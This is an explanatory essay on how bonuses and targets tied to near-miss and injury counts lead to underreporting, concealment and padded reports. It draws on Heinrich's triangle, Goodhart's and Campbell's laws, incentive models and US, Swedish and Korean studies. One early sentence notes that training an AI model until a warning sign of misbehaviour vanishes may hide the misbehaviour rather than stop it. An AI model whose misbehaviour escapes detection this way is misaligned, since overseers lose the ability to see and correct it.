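# Underreporting and gaming when near-miss counts become performance targets

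## What does a count of near misses measure, and what can change it?

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a crane dropping its load on empty ground or a forklift stopping a hand's width from a colleague. Factories, building sites, hospitals and airlines count near misses and minor injuries. Both are precursors, meaning observable events that people take as signs of worse to come. In the United States, much of the attention goes to recordable injuries, which are work injuries that the rules require employers to log, generally because they need more than first aid.

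Organisations count precursors to learn from them, but many also use the counts to judge people. A low injury rate can earn a bonus or win a contract, and a high one can keep a manager from being promoted. People judged this way have a reason to improve the number, and they can do so without preventing accidents. An injured worker can keep quiet, a supervisor can describe an injury as too slight to log, and a crew with no near misses can make some up if the employer demands reports. Developers of AI systems face a related problem when they find a warning sign of misbehaviour in a model, since they can train the model until the sign disappears without knowing whether the misbehaviour has stopped too.

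### Why organisations count small events

Serious accidents are too rare to show quickly whether a plant has become safer. Suppose a plant averages one serious injury a year. If these injuries occur independently, the plant has about a 37% chance of a year with no serious injuries. Halving the risk would raise that chance to about 61%, but managers would need many years to notice the difference. Now suppose the same plant has 300 near misses a year and records every one. Chance would typically change that count by about 17 from one year to the next, so a fall to 150 would stand out at once.

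Counting near misses only helps if small events are related to large ones. The best-known argument that they are rests on a set of ratios. Herbert Heinrich, an American pioneer of accident prevention, estimated in 1931 that of every 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major or lost-time injury. Safety trainers usually draw this as a triangle. Later researchers produced other triangles, which Mike Williamsen, a safety consultant, summarises in ForConstructionPros' *Improve Jobsite Safety by Getting Workers to Report Near Misses*. In 1969, Bird and Germain used 1.75 million incident reports from 297 organisations and found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 events with no loss for each serious accident. In 1993, Britain's Health and Safety Executive estimated seven first-aid injuries and 189 non-injury cases for each injury that cost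 more than three days' work. The categories differ, so the triangles are not strictly comparable, but the figure at the base ranges from 189 to 600, which is too wide a spread to suggest a fixed ratio.

Heinrich's own numbers rest on data that nobody can now inspect. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, looked for the research and did not find it. A co-author of the fifth edition of Heinrich's book said that he and his colleague had only the earlier editions to work from. The text also changed between editions with no mention of new data. In 1931 Heinrich wrote that all 330 accidents had the same cause. The second edition changed this to accidents "of the same kind", and the third added that they involved the same person. Manuele tests that version on a construction worker who backs into an unguarded floor opening on the tenth storey. By the ratio, the worker has ten chances in eleven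 of escaping unhurt. The fourth edition, published 28 years after the first, gave the ratio's basis as more than 5,000 cases. Manuele calculates that over 4,500 of them would have had to be records of accidents that hurt nobody to produce the ratio, yet Heinrich himself had written that hardly any such data existed.

People also misread the top of the triangle. Heinrich's "major" injury was any case reported to an insurer or to the state compensation commissioner, and his "minor" injury was a scratch or bruise that needed first aid. Manuele observes that nearly every recordable injury today would be major under those definitions. He describes a safety director who thought that one death and 30 injuries with days off work had confirmed Heinrich's ratio, when all 31 cases belonged in the top category. Heinrich's figures therefore give no ratio between recordable injuries and deaths, so a company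 can't use them to estimate its risk of a fatal accident from its injury log.

Manuele also cites insurance data showing that claims for injured American workers became less frequent between 1999 and 2003. Claims worth less than $2,000 fell most. The drop was about a third as large for claims between $10,000 and $50,000, and about a fifth as large for claims above $50,000. He concludes that reducing the frequency of injuries does not reduce severe injuries by the same proportion. He may well be right, but the figures would look much the same if workers had stopped filing small claims, which are the easiest to forgo.

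The triangle combines two ideas, which *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle* (2018), a study using safety data from more than 25,000 establishments, lists separately. One is that lower-severity events stand in a ratio to higher-severity ones, and the other is that both have similar causes. If a near miss and a death can share a cause, investigators can learn from the near miss even when no fixed ratio exists. But a manager who treats a falling count as proof of falling risk is making the much stronger assumption that the ratio holds steady. Although Manuele opposes the triangle, he grants that frequent accidents may predict severe ones where a high energy source is present, as with powered vehicles or electrical contact. A plain count wrongly gives a near miss with a live cable the same weight as a paper cut.

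### What goes into the recorded number

Even with a perfect ratio there would be a further gap, between the events that happen and the events in the record. A simple identity describes it:

recorded count = events that occurred × reporting share × share classified as countable + invented reports

The reporting share is the fraction of events that somebody reported. The classified share is the fraction of those reports that the organisation accepts into the count. Suppose a site has 100 events in a year, workers report 60% of them, and the office counts 90% of the reports. The recorded count is then 54. The table shows several things that could happen the following year.

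| What changed | Events | Reporting share | Share classified as countable | Invented reports | Recorded count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60% | 90% | 0 | 54 |
| Less reporting, narrower classification | 100 | 35% | 80% | 0 | 28 |
| Prevention of 48 events | 52 | 60% | 90% | 0 | 28 |
| More events, far less reporting | 140 | 25% | 80% | 0 | 28 |
| Workers invent reports to fill a quota | 100 | 60% | 90% | 40 | 94 |

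The site could record 28 near misses because it prevented nearly half its events, because people reported and classified fewer events while nothing improved, or because events rose by 40% and most went unreported. Nobody can tell which happened from the count alone. That takes outside information, such as a second source that catches some of the same events, which an analyst can use to estimate the share reported.

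Because the terms multiply, modest changes can combine into the sort of result that a company would put in its annual report. In the second row of the table, the fall in reporting alone would take the recorded count from 54 to between 31 and 32, and the narrower classification alone would take it to 48. Together they reduce it by 48%.

A count of near misses can show a trend even if workers report only a small share of them. If they report 20% every year, the total is far too low, but when the count halves, the number of near misses has also halved. The trend becomes unreliable when the share changes, and the worst case is when it changes because somebody is watching the count.

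The shares can be well below 100% even when no bonus depends on the count. Occupational Health & Safety's *When Good Safety Numbers Hide Great Risks* cites a 1999 workplace case study by Pransky and colleagues in which fewer than 5% of workers had officially reported harm from their job over the previous year, although more than 85% described work-related symptoms. Not every symptom is a recordable injury, but 30% had lost time or had their work restricted, which is harder to dismiss. The same article attributes much misclassification to honest confusion, since clerks have to judge where first aid ends and medical treatment begins, and whether work caused the problem.

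The boundary is looser still for near misses. According to the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, Heinrich's "non-injury accident" damaged property without hurting anyone. Williamsen writes that a near miss causes no damage either, but advises employers to accept as a near miss any condition that a worker believes to be unsafe. If an employer took that advice, the count would jump on the day the definition changed, even though the hazards were the same. Comparing two companies' near-miss totals is therefore almost meaningless unless somebody has checked that both count the same things.

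### Targets to keep the count low, and targets to keep it high

Most safety targets are met by keeping a number low, such as recordable injuries, lost days or rule violations. Such a target gives workers and managers a reason to lower every term they can influence. They can lower the number of events, which is what the organisation wants, but they can also lower the reporting share by staying silent or the classified share by calling an injury first aid. Nobody gains by inventing an injury, so the last term stays near zero.

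Other targets require a high count, typically of near-miss reports or hazard observations, on the reasoning that the events are happening anyway and the organisation wants to hear about them. To raise the count, workers may report more of what they see and the office may be more generous about what counts, but a worker with a quota can also invent a report. Crews even have a slight incentive to let events continue, because a crew that relies on a leaking valve for its weekly report loses that source when a fitter repairs it.

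Williamsen's article describes a power-plant construction site in Louisiana where the target was to keep the near-miss count high. Managers posted each crew's number of reports on notice boards and rewarded the best crews with parking privileges, lunches and permission to leave five minutes early. Reports rose from one or two a month to about 230 a week. The workforce also grew, but by the article's figures, reports per employee still rose more than a hundredfold. No site becomes a hundred times more dangerous while keeping a low injury rate, so almost all of the rise must have come from fuller reporting, padding or a broader definition of a near miss. If the definition stayed the same and none of the later reports were padding, the early reports captured less than 1% of reportable near misses. The article gives no way to check either condition.

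The site also logged 3.1 million working hours without a lost-time injury. Williamsen treats this as the resulting benefit, and it may have been, but he has no comparison site, and the identity also applies to counts of lost-time injuries.

He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a site with fewer than 50 near-miss reports per minor injury probably has barriers to reporting. This seems reasonable as a private diagnostic, but publishing it as a target would combine both kinds of pressure in one figure, because a site manager could reach 50 to 1 by collecting more near-miss reports or by recording fewer minor injuries. Occupational Health & Safety, which favours more reporting, warns employers against chasing report counts because a flood of poor reports convinces workers that speaking up only creates paperwork. It also expects near-miss reports to increase when a site starts to improve,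 so a rising count is as hard to interpret as a falling one.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two general statements about targets appear very often in this literature, usually in a later paraphrase. The original wordings are slightly different and more useful.

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018) recounts how he came to this view. Central banks in the early 1970s wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they chose a measure of the money supply that had closely tracked national income and set targets for it. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and to Goodhart the breakdown seemed worst for the measures chosen as targets. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart,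 1984), which grew out of the same period, examines the troubles that followed when the British authorities changed their approach to monetary policy in 1971.

Goodhart meant his original statement as a joke, and says that it had some limited observation behind it and no deeper analysis. Marilyn Strathern restated it in 1997 in the familiar form, that a measure which becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure". Her wording is about the measure itself, whereas Goodhart says only that a relationship between the measure and something else tends to collapse. For near misses, that relationship is between the recorded count and the number of events. The identity shows how it can collapse, because the two move together only as long as the reporting and classified shares stay the same, and a target gives people a reason to change those shares.

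Goodhart also points out that the authority that sets a target often wants to announce success, so it may go easy on people who manipulate the figures. In a company, a manager whose bonus depends on the injury rate might not ask why the first-aid room is busy when few injuries are reported.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, arrived at a similar law at about the same time. The more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to spoil the process it was meant to track. Campbell took an example from police forces that were judged on their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could leave a citizen's complaint unrecorded until they had solved the case, which lowered the reporting share. A burglar caught in the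 act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, possibly including some he had not committed, which added invented entries to the count. The burglars who confessed to the most crimes got the lightest sentences, so the courts were doing their job worse. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, though he took it seriously.

### When a reward reduces risk

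Both laws are warnings, and neither provides a way to estimate how much damage a target will do or whether it could still do some good. Economists address those questions with a model from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). Holmstrom and Milgrom developed it to explain why employers so often pay a fixed wage even when they could measure output and pay for it. In the simpler models of the time, a worker had one task, and more pay for measured output brought more output. In their model, the worker has several tasks and limited attention to divide among them.

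Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. The scores reflect basic skills but mostly miss curiosity and clear writing, so rewarding them leads the teacher to spend more time on basic skills and less on everything else. It can also lead the teacher to do things the employer never wanted. They mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave pupils the answers to a statewide test in 1989.

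In the formal version the employer pays a fixed sum plus a commission on each measured result. The worker puts effort into each task until a little more of it would cost as much, in trouble and fatigue, as the commission brings in. When there are two tasks and the employer can measure only one of them, the best commission on that task is proportional to

$$B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the benefits to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. $C_{22}$ is how steeply the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. $C_{12}$ is how much harder it gets when the worker does more of the measured one. If the tasks compete for the same attention, $C_{12}$ is positive and the best commission shrinks. It can reach zero or go below it, even though the measured task is worth doing and the employer can measure it perfectly.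 If doing one task makes the other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative and the best commission grows. (The full formula also divides by a term that rises with the noise in the measurement and with the worker's dislike of risky pay.)

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract pays no commission when the unmeasured part of the work is indispensable and draws on the same pool of attention as the measured part. This result relies on their assumption that people will do a fair amount of work for a flat wage because, up to some limit, they do not mind working. Applied to safety, a flat wage looks best where honest reporting is indispensable, hard to measure and in competition with whatever earns the bonus. This extends their argument, since they do not discuss injuries.

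They do note that workers may be able to manipulate the measure, and that an employer should weigh the waste from manipulation against the real effort that the reward brings out. In an invented example, a crew receives $100 for each injury by which its recorded count falls. It can prevent injuries, which costs it $10 for the first, $20 for the second, $30 for the third and so on, as it runs out of easy hazards to fix. It can also conceal them, which costs $2.50 for the first, $5 for the second and so on, because hiding injuries is easy at first but gets harder as more people have to keep quiet. The crew keeps doing each until the next injury would cost more than $100 to prevent or conceal. It therefore prevents 10 injuries and conceals 40, so a fifth of the recorded improvement is real.

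Doubling the bonus doubles both the injuries prevented and the injuries concealed, so their proportion stays the same. Changing the cost of concealment alters the proportion. If the employer audits the clinic's files, so that the first concealed injury costs the crew $50 and the second $100, the crew still prevents 10 injuries but conceals only two, so most of the improvement is real.

The bonus reduced injuries in both versions, so a site can become safer even as its count becomes less accurate. Evidence that workers hide injuries under a bonus scheme is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the scheme has made them less safe. To show that, the model would have to include another effect. Prevention and concealment might draw on the same limited attention, in which case the crew will favour whichever removes an injury from the record with less effort. If that is concealment, the bonus may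 lead to no prevention at all, or even displace some that the crew was already doing. Concealment might also do damage of its own, because nobody investigates an unreported accident and the hazard is still there for the next shift. The invented case leaves out both effects, and real workplaces probably have some of each.

So the model predicts that a reward for a low count will reduce risk when the people who receive it can remove hazards, when doing so takes little effort compared with hiding the results, and when the injuries they prevent share causes with serious injuries, or at least do not take attention away from them. A bonus for office managers who control the budget for machine guards meets the first condition better than a bonus for the people who work at the machines. The effect of a target for a high count depends on how much effort it takes to notice a real hazard compared with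 making one up, and making one up seldom takes much.

In their analysis of job design, Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer does best to give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one person, with strong incentives, and the hardest to another, with weak ones. For injury counts, this would suggest that nobody whose pay depends on the record should keep it. They concede that tasks cannot always be separated in this way. Separation is difficult for injuries because the worker who sprains a wrist is always the first to know about it.

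Severe injuries are also harder to conceal. A worker can go home with a sore back and say nothing, but a severed finger involves an ambulance, a hospital and probably a lawyer. If a bonus lowers injury counts mainly through concealment, recorded strains and bruises should fall steeply, and recorded amputations and deaths only slightly.

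## Do bonuses and penalties tied to injury counts suppress reporting?

Workers leave many injuries unreported, probably partly because they fear punishment. Several safety experts suspect that bonuses make the problem worse, but this is much less certain. Few researchers have tested the idea, and in a survey of more than 1,000 carpenters, reporting was if anything a little more common on sites that offered prizes for avoiding injury.

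### How much goes unreported

*Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 American studies. Depending on the study, 20% to 91% of workers had not reported their injuries or illnesses to managers or to workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for treatment and lost wages after an injury at work.

The range is so wide partly because the studies counted different things. The 20% comes from *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues, 2013) and appears to be the share of injured carpenters who had never reported an injury in their careers. It would exclude a carpenter who reported one injury and hid five. The 91% is the share of nursing-home workers with recent back pain who filed no compensation claim, and some of that pain was probably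 too slight to justify one. Even within one group of workers, the rate depends on what is counted. *Construction Workers' Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries* (Moore, Cigularov and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of hotel room cleaners in which 67% had failed to report pain from their work but only 18% had failed to report an injury.

Workers are more likely to report severe injuries. In a Michigan study by Rosenman and colleagues, which the review includes, 74% of workers with a diagnosed repetitive-strain condition filed no claim. Among those who had missed more than a week of work, 25% still filed no claim.

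Most of these figures depend on what workers remember and choose to tell a researcher. Swedish records allow a different kind of estimate because two separate bodies collect injury reports. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* (Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues, 2021) compared the official register, which employers report to, with the files of an insurance company, which employees report to directly. For 2013, the register held 70,063 injuries and the insurer's files held 44,075, with 31,189 in both. The register therefore contained about 71% of the injuries in the insurer's files. If it contained the same proportion of all injuries, the total was about 99,000, and the 82,949 that appeared in at least one source left out about 16% of them.

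This method, called capture–recapture, assumes that a worker who reports an injury to one body is no more likely than anyone else to report it to the other. A worker afraid to admit an injury would probably tell neither, in which case 16% is too low. The figure is also hard to compare with American ones because it counts only injuries missing from both the official register and the insurer's records, whereas the register alone missed about 29%.

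In 2008, Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti compared employers' own injury logs with an insurer's records for 37 construction companies, using 2,400 workers' injuries and claims from the building of a large semiconductor factory. According to Park and Yoon (2021), in *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, companies with a poor safety climate, where managers did not seem to take safety seriously, left 81% of eligible injuries unreported, compared with 47% at companies with a good climate.

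These figures count injuries missing from company logs. They don't measure workers' silence, because the insurer would have had no record if the workers hadn't told somebody. In *accident under reporting and safety climate*, Probst's research group at Washington State University distinguishes between employees not telling their employer and employers not telling the authorities. An injury has to be reported at both stages to reach the official statistics, and a bonus could discourage reporting at either.

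None of this yet shows that incentives suppress reporting, because workers also fail to report injuries when they think them trivial, don't know the procedure or find the forms too long. A company that pays bonuses and misses half its injuries may have missed just as many before it introduced them. To measure a bonus's effect, researchers have to compare workplaces with and without one, or the same workplace before and after the bonus was introduced.

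### A survey of carpenters

Lipscomb and colleagues gave an anonymous form to apprentice carpenters in the classrooms of three union training programmes, in St Louis, Chicago and southern Illinois. Of those approached, 1,020 (85%) took part. The form asked whether the construction site where they currently worked used any of eight safety practices, and how often people there reported injuries. Some 46% answered "always" or "most of the time", and over 30% said that people rarely or almost never reported them.

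The table shows how the answers varied with each practice. The prevalence ratio is the share of apprentices on sites with the practice who described reporting as frequent, divided by the same share on sites without it. A ratio below 1 means less reporting where the practice existed.

| Practice on the current site | Apprentices working under it | Share who said reporting was frequent | Prevalence ratio (95% interval) |
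|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline, or threats of it, for having an injury | 70 | 24% | 0.51 (0.34–0.78) |
| Rewards for individuals without injuries | 138 | 56% | 1.23 (1.04–1.46) |
| Rewards for crews with few reported injuries | 84 | 57% | 1.26 (1.03–1.53) |
| Rewards for supervisors with few reported injuries | 58 | 47% | 1.00 (0.75–1.33) |
| Discipline for failing to report an injury | 165 | 48% | 1.04 (0.87–1.24) |
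| Drug or alcohol tests after an injury | 470 | 50% | 1.14 (0.99–1.30) |
| Penalties for too many days off | 158 | 49% | 1.06 (0.89–1.26) |
| Coaching that blames injuries mainly on unsafe behaviour | 221 | 53% | 1.22 (1.04–1.43) |

Frequent reporting was about half as common on sites that disciplined injured workers. Apprentices on these sites were also less than half as likely to feel they could report an injury without worrying about their job (ratio 0.46). Rewards for individuals made almost no difference to that feeling (0.99), and the differences for crew and supervisor rewards (0.94 and 0.91) were small enough to be due to chance.

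The survey has a clear advantage over company records because it asks directly about the share of injuries that workers report. But the answers are impressions, and each apprentice described both the employer's practices and the level of reporting. An apprentice who dislikes an employer might be more likely to say both that the company punishes injured workers and that nobody reports injuries. The result for discipline also rests on only 70 people, 17 of whom described reporting as frequent. Chance is unlikely to explain the result, since the whole interval is well below 1, but resentment or some other feature of a badly run site could account for part of the gap.

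The results for rewards are weaker still. With eight practices tested, one or two could well stand out by chance, and the intervals for individual and crew rewards only just exclude 1. Sites with rewards also tended to have safety coaching, so they may simply have been the sites with organised safety departments and a working procedure for reports. Lipscomb and colleagues found that adjusting for the training programme, time in the trade and time with the employer did not change the results, but they had too few apprentices to separate the practices from one another. Also, if a bonus persuades people to hide injuries from their workmates as well as from the foreman, an apprentice will hear only about the reported ones and conclude that most injuries are reported.

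The lack of association between supervisors' rewards and reporting may mean little, because apprentices don't necessarily know how their foreman is paid. Lipscomb and colleagues warn against taking the missing associations as proof that the programmes have no effect.

### What US auditors found in 2012

Shortly before the carpenters' survey appeared, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, published *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012). The report distinguishes rate-based incentives, which reward low injury numbers, from behaviour-based ones, which reward acts such as pointing out a hazard. From a national survey, GAO estimated that 22% of American manufacturers with more than ten workers had rate-based incentives in 2010 and 14% had behaviour-based ones. Penalties were far more common, with about 69% of manufacturers disciplining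 workers for unsafe behaviour and 56% testing for drugs or alcohol after an incident.

Rate-based incentives were most common at large companies (45%, compared with about 12% of small ones). They were also more common among manufacturers whose customers had asked to see their injury rates before signing a contract (38%) than among contractors whose customers had not asked (13%). This is consistent with companies passing pressure from customers on to their workers, but customers may also be more likely to ask large companies, which have more programmes of every kind.

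GAO then searched for American research published from 2001 to 2011 and found only six acceptable studies of safety incentives. Three used the injury rate as their outcome, so a lower rate could mean either fewer injuries or less reporting. A fourth looked at safe working practices. The remaining two examined reporting, and neither found an effect, but only one of them studied rewards for low injury numbers. The other studied behaviour-based incentives.

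*Nurses' Inclination to Report Work-Related Injuries* (Geiger Brown, Trinkoff and colleagues, 2005) surveyed nurses in two states by post. The 1,163 nurses in the analysis said how often their workplace filed a report when a nurse was injured. The odds that a nurse answered "each time" were 1.42 times as high at workplaces with a safety incentive, with a 95% interval from 0.78 to 2.58. GAO's table lists this as "no effect", but only 5% of the nurses, or roughly 60 people, worked under an incentive. The interval is consistent with anything from a moderate fall in reporting to a large rise, so the study shows very little about bonuses either way.

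Among the same nurses, those who said fear of blame or punishment did not affect whether they filed a report had 3.22 times the odds of reporting consistently (2.12–4.90). In both this survey and the carpenters' survey, reporting differed greatly with workers' answers about punishment but not with their answers about prizes.

GAO also interviewed more than 50 experts and industry officials. Several thought that rate-based incentives could discourage reporting, especially when the reward is large and the injury is minor or easy to hide. Some said the research is thin because researchers usually cannot see workers' medical records, so they cannot identify people who were hurt and did not report it. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means the experts' suspicion rests mostly on experience and common sense.

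GAO's report opens with the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, which killed 15 workers. The refinery had tied bonuses to low injury rates, and an independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. The case explains why Congress was worried, but it doesn't show that the bonuses suppressed reporting, because workers can fear reprisals even where no bonuses are paid.

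### How a penalty or a bonus could silence a worker

The most direct reason to hide an injury is to avoid punishment for it. An employer can punish the injury itself, as on the 70 carpenters' sites, or the unsafe act behind it, such as working without gloves. A rule about gloves need not discourage reporting if supervisors enforce it every day. But if they check only after somebody gets hurt, a worker who reports a cut hand also admits taking off a glove. The punishment may be only embarrassment. Union officials told GAO that making injured workers wear identifying clothes, such as an orange vest, could discourage reporting.

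The fear that carpenters expressed in their comments was mostly about losing work. Several wrote that an injured worker would be laid off, sometimes months later and for some other stated reason. Workers can believe this will happen even without a written policy. The Swedish estimates are consistent with this. Kreshpaj and colleagues found that 22.6% of injuries to workers with insecure, poorly paid jobs appeared in neither source, compared with 15.0% for workers in steadier employment.

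Some employers try to counter this by threatening to discipline workers who don't report injuries. Of the carpenters, 165 worked on such sites, but reporting there was no better than elsewhere. Lipscomb and colleagues suggest that the people in charge may want different things. A safety officer may insist on a report while the foreman, whom the worker has to deal with every morning, would still like to get rid of whoever files it.

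A worker who reports an injury may lose a bonus, but the bonus is often small. GAO gives the example of a $100 payment for a year without a reported injury. If losing a job would cost a worker ten weeks' pay at $1,000 a week, a 1% chance of dismissal would discourage reporting as much as the certain loss of the $100. This may be why the surveys find more signs that workers keep quiet out of fear than to collect a bonus. It also suggests that a bonus of several thousand dollars could discourage reporting much more than a gift card does.

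Moore and colleagues posted a survey to 614 construction union members in the north-west of the United States, mostly plumbers and pipefitters, and 135 replied. Thirty-six said they had at some time failed to report an injury, and ticked their reasons on a list. The most common reason, given by 26 of them, was that the injury was small. Nine had feared that no contractor would hire them again, eight had feared losing their current job, and five had wanted the safety bonus. Only workers who had been offered a bonus could hide an injury to protect it, so unless all 36 had been offered one, the proportion among those who had must be higher than five in 36.

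Bonuses can also suppress reporting through their effect on managers. Pransky and colleagues (1999), in *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace*, studied three industrial facilities with safety incentives, where official reports covered only a small part of the harm that workers described. Few of the workers' reasons for not reporting involved prizes. According to Moore and colleagues' account of the study, 27% thought their symptoms too mild to take to the plant nurse and 10% feared disciplinary action. Another 25% had already seen the nurse, who had treated them or arranged lighter duties, but their symptoms had come back when they returned to their usual work. The managers were aiming for zero reported injuries and often misunderstood which injuries they had to record.

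Pransky and colleagues conclude that the incentives had an "indirect, but significant negative influence" on reporting. This is plausible, since a manager with a target of zero has little reason to make reporting easy or to learn the rules on what counts. But they did not compare these facilities with similar ones that had no incentives, or with the same facilities in earlier years, and they acknowledge that such a comparison is needed to establish the programmes' role.

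Group rewards add pressure from colleagues. If each member of a 20-person crew will receive $100 for a quarter without injuries, a worker who reports a sprain loses $100 but costs the crew as a whole $2,000. Experts told GAO they were particularly worried about group rewards. One carpenter described the talk on site: "Don't report it and we'll get a bonus at 100 days." But another thought prizes were the only thing that worked, because people tried harder to be safe.

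Beyond such remarks, there is little evidence of how often group rewards have this effect. Only one of Moore and colleagues' 36 workers mentioned fear of costing colleagues their bonus, and in the carpenters' survey, crew rewards were associated with slightly more reporting. Workers can also feel responsible for their colleagues even when there is no reward. Park and Yoon asked employees of a large Korean electronics company why they had not reported aches and pains. Of the 573 who gave reasons, 305 had not wanted to make trouble for their department and supervisors, and 112 had not wanted to burden their co-workers. A group bonus would give such workers a financial reason as well.

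Drug tests after an injury make reporting risky mainly for workers who expect to fail. GAO found one study of the effect, by Morantz and Mas, who examined a large retail chain in 2008 and found evidence that testing may discourage reports of minor injuries that are easy to hide. In the carpenters' survey, however, reporting was about the same or slightly better on sites with testing. The two results can both be right if only a few workers on each site use drugs, because their silence would hardly change an apprentice's general impression of how often people report.

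Workers who hide an injury can still see a doctor through private health insurance. About 15% of the carpenters knew of colleagues who had used it for a work injury, and another 42% did not know whether anybody had. The 150 who knew of cases could give more than one reason. Almost two-thirds said that employers looked unfavourably on workers who filed compensation claims, or might lay them off. About 41% said that private insurance was less trouble, 37% mentioned discipline or the loss of prizes, 31% mentioned drug tests, and 31% said that using private insurance helped keep the employer's premiums low.

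Most union carpenters have health insurance through their union, so they can get a work injury treated without adding to their employer's injury record. The bill goes to a fund that the union negotiated. Some carpenters said that foremen had told people to go to hospital on their own insurance.

### Is the problem exaggerated?

An employer could reasonably object that this research makes underreporting look worse than it is. Many of the studies count every ache as an unreported injury. Most people who don't report an injury say it was small, and they may well be right. Workers also have a reason to overreport, because they can receive compensation, and one of the carpenters remarked that people might report injuries that never happened.

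The employer could also cite federal inspections, in which the most common recording mistakes look more like carelessness than concealment. Between 2009 and October 2011, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, checked 264 worksites by comparing injury logs with workers' medical records and interviewing staff. GAO's analysis found that almost half had mistakes that would have altered their injury rate, but the most common mistakes were fairly minor, such as recording an injury correctly but giving the wrong number of days off.

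The objection is right that serious injuries are less likely to go unrecorded. In Sweden, only 3.4% of injuries that put somebody in hospital appeared in neither source, compared with 18.1% of those that led to no hospital or specialist care. But the injuries without such care made up 82% of all those on record, so the count consists mainly of the injuries that are easiest to hide. Hiding a fair number of them could change a company's rate considerably even if it logged every serious injury.

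The inspections are weaker evidence than they seem. OSHA did not choose a nationally representative set of worksites, so the results cannot give a national rate. Inspectors interviewed workers, but they could still find an injury the company already knew about more easily than one a worker had kept quiet.

Some injury records are also implausibly low. The Korean company that Park and Yoon surveyed had received no reports of work-related muscle or joint disorders since 2016. In an anonymous survey in 2017, 1,580 of 2,862 respondents had felt pain or discomfort in the past year, and 653 of them thought that work accounted for at least half of it. Only 11.7% of those invited had answered, and people in pain may have been more likely to take part, but even if nobody else at the company had any pain, those 653 people contrast sharply with the absence of reports. The company's clinic was already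 looking after 445 employees with severe, recurring pain in 2016. Some of these cases would not have qualified as occupational injuries, since Korean law requires more than three days of medical treatment, but it is hard to believe that none did.

Employers can rarely conceal deaths, so fatality rates provide a check on a country's injury reporting. Park and Yoon note that South Korea's rate of non-fatal injuries was a fifth of the average in 15 European Union countries, while its rate of fatal injuries was five times as high. Countries define injuries differently and have different mixes of industry, which must explain part of the contrast. These differences are unlikely to explain all of it, so some non-fatal injuries in South Korea probably went unreported.

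The employer's case therefore fails as a claim about underreporting in general, but it is much stronger as a defence of bonuses. Neither the Swedish nor the Korean figures concern bonuses, and Lipscomb and colleagues describe a reward scheme that does not seem to have suppressed reporting. On a large university building project in Colorado, workers and supervisors both received rewards for few injuries. The project also penalised people for failing to report and worked to remove hazards. Its records showed quite high rates of minor injury and few serious injuries. If the rewards had discouraged reporting, minor injuries should have been the first to go unrecorded.

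GAO took a similar view, that an incentive that discourages reporting at one company may have no effect at another where people trust their managers. This fits the evidence but is hard to disprove. Three of the four studies GAO found on safety culture and reporting linked a good culture to more reporting, but all four had methodological weaknesses, and two of the three shared an author.

### How the US regulator responded, up to 2012

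OSHA uses employers' injury records to decide which worksites to inspect, so an employer whose workers hide injuries may avoid an inspection that would have found the hazards.

OSHA first attempted a rule on the subject in 2000, when it issued a standard on ergonomic injuries that required employers to make sure their policies did not discourage workers from reporting such injuries. Congress struck down the whole standard the following year. OSHA officials later told GAO that the agency could probably regulate safety incentives but had given priority to serious physical hazards.

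That left OSHA with two older powers, to penalise employers for inaccurate logs and to act against those who retaliated against workers for reporting. When it began its inspections of injury records in 2009, it told inspectors to consider whether an incentive programme had contributed to any underreporting. If so, they could treat the violation as wilful and seek a larger penalty. It did not tell them how to judge this. One local official said the penalty would be the same with or without an incentive programme.

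OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs exempt companies with exemplary safety systems from routine inspections. In June 2011 the agency barred participating companies from rewarding workers for low injury numbers and encouraged incentives that promote accurate reporting. One regional office estimated that almost 20% of its participants were breaking the new policy. But OSHA was itself rewarding companies for low injury numbers, since they also needed a below-average injury rate to stay in the programs.

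GAO recommended in 2012 that OSHA extend the ban to its other cooperative programmes and explain the issue in its inspectors' manual, and OSHA agreed. In March of that year, OSHA had already told its regional officials that an incentive that discourages reporting might break the law against retaliation as well as the recordkeeping rules. A worker who lost a bonus for reporting an injury could therefore file a complaint, but had only 30 days to do so and no guarantee of anonymity. The retaliation law was less useful when a bonus led a worker to hide an injury, because a worker who stayed silent and collected the money had not been retaliated against.

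## When the count falls, does the risk fall too?

A bonus may reduce the risk of injury even if it also leads workers to hide injuries. Researchers can check by comparing the count with an anchor outcome, one that is hard to hide or relabel, such as a death or an amputation. If recorded cuts and bruises fall after a company introduces a bonus but amputations do not, workers have probably stopped reporting some of the cuts and bruises. This pattern doesn't prove underreporting, because some kinds of prevention also produce it. At most companies, severe injuries are also too rare to show a clear trend.

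### Comparing minor injuries with severe ones

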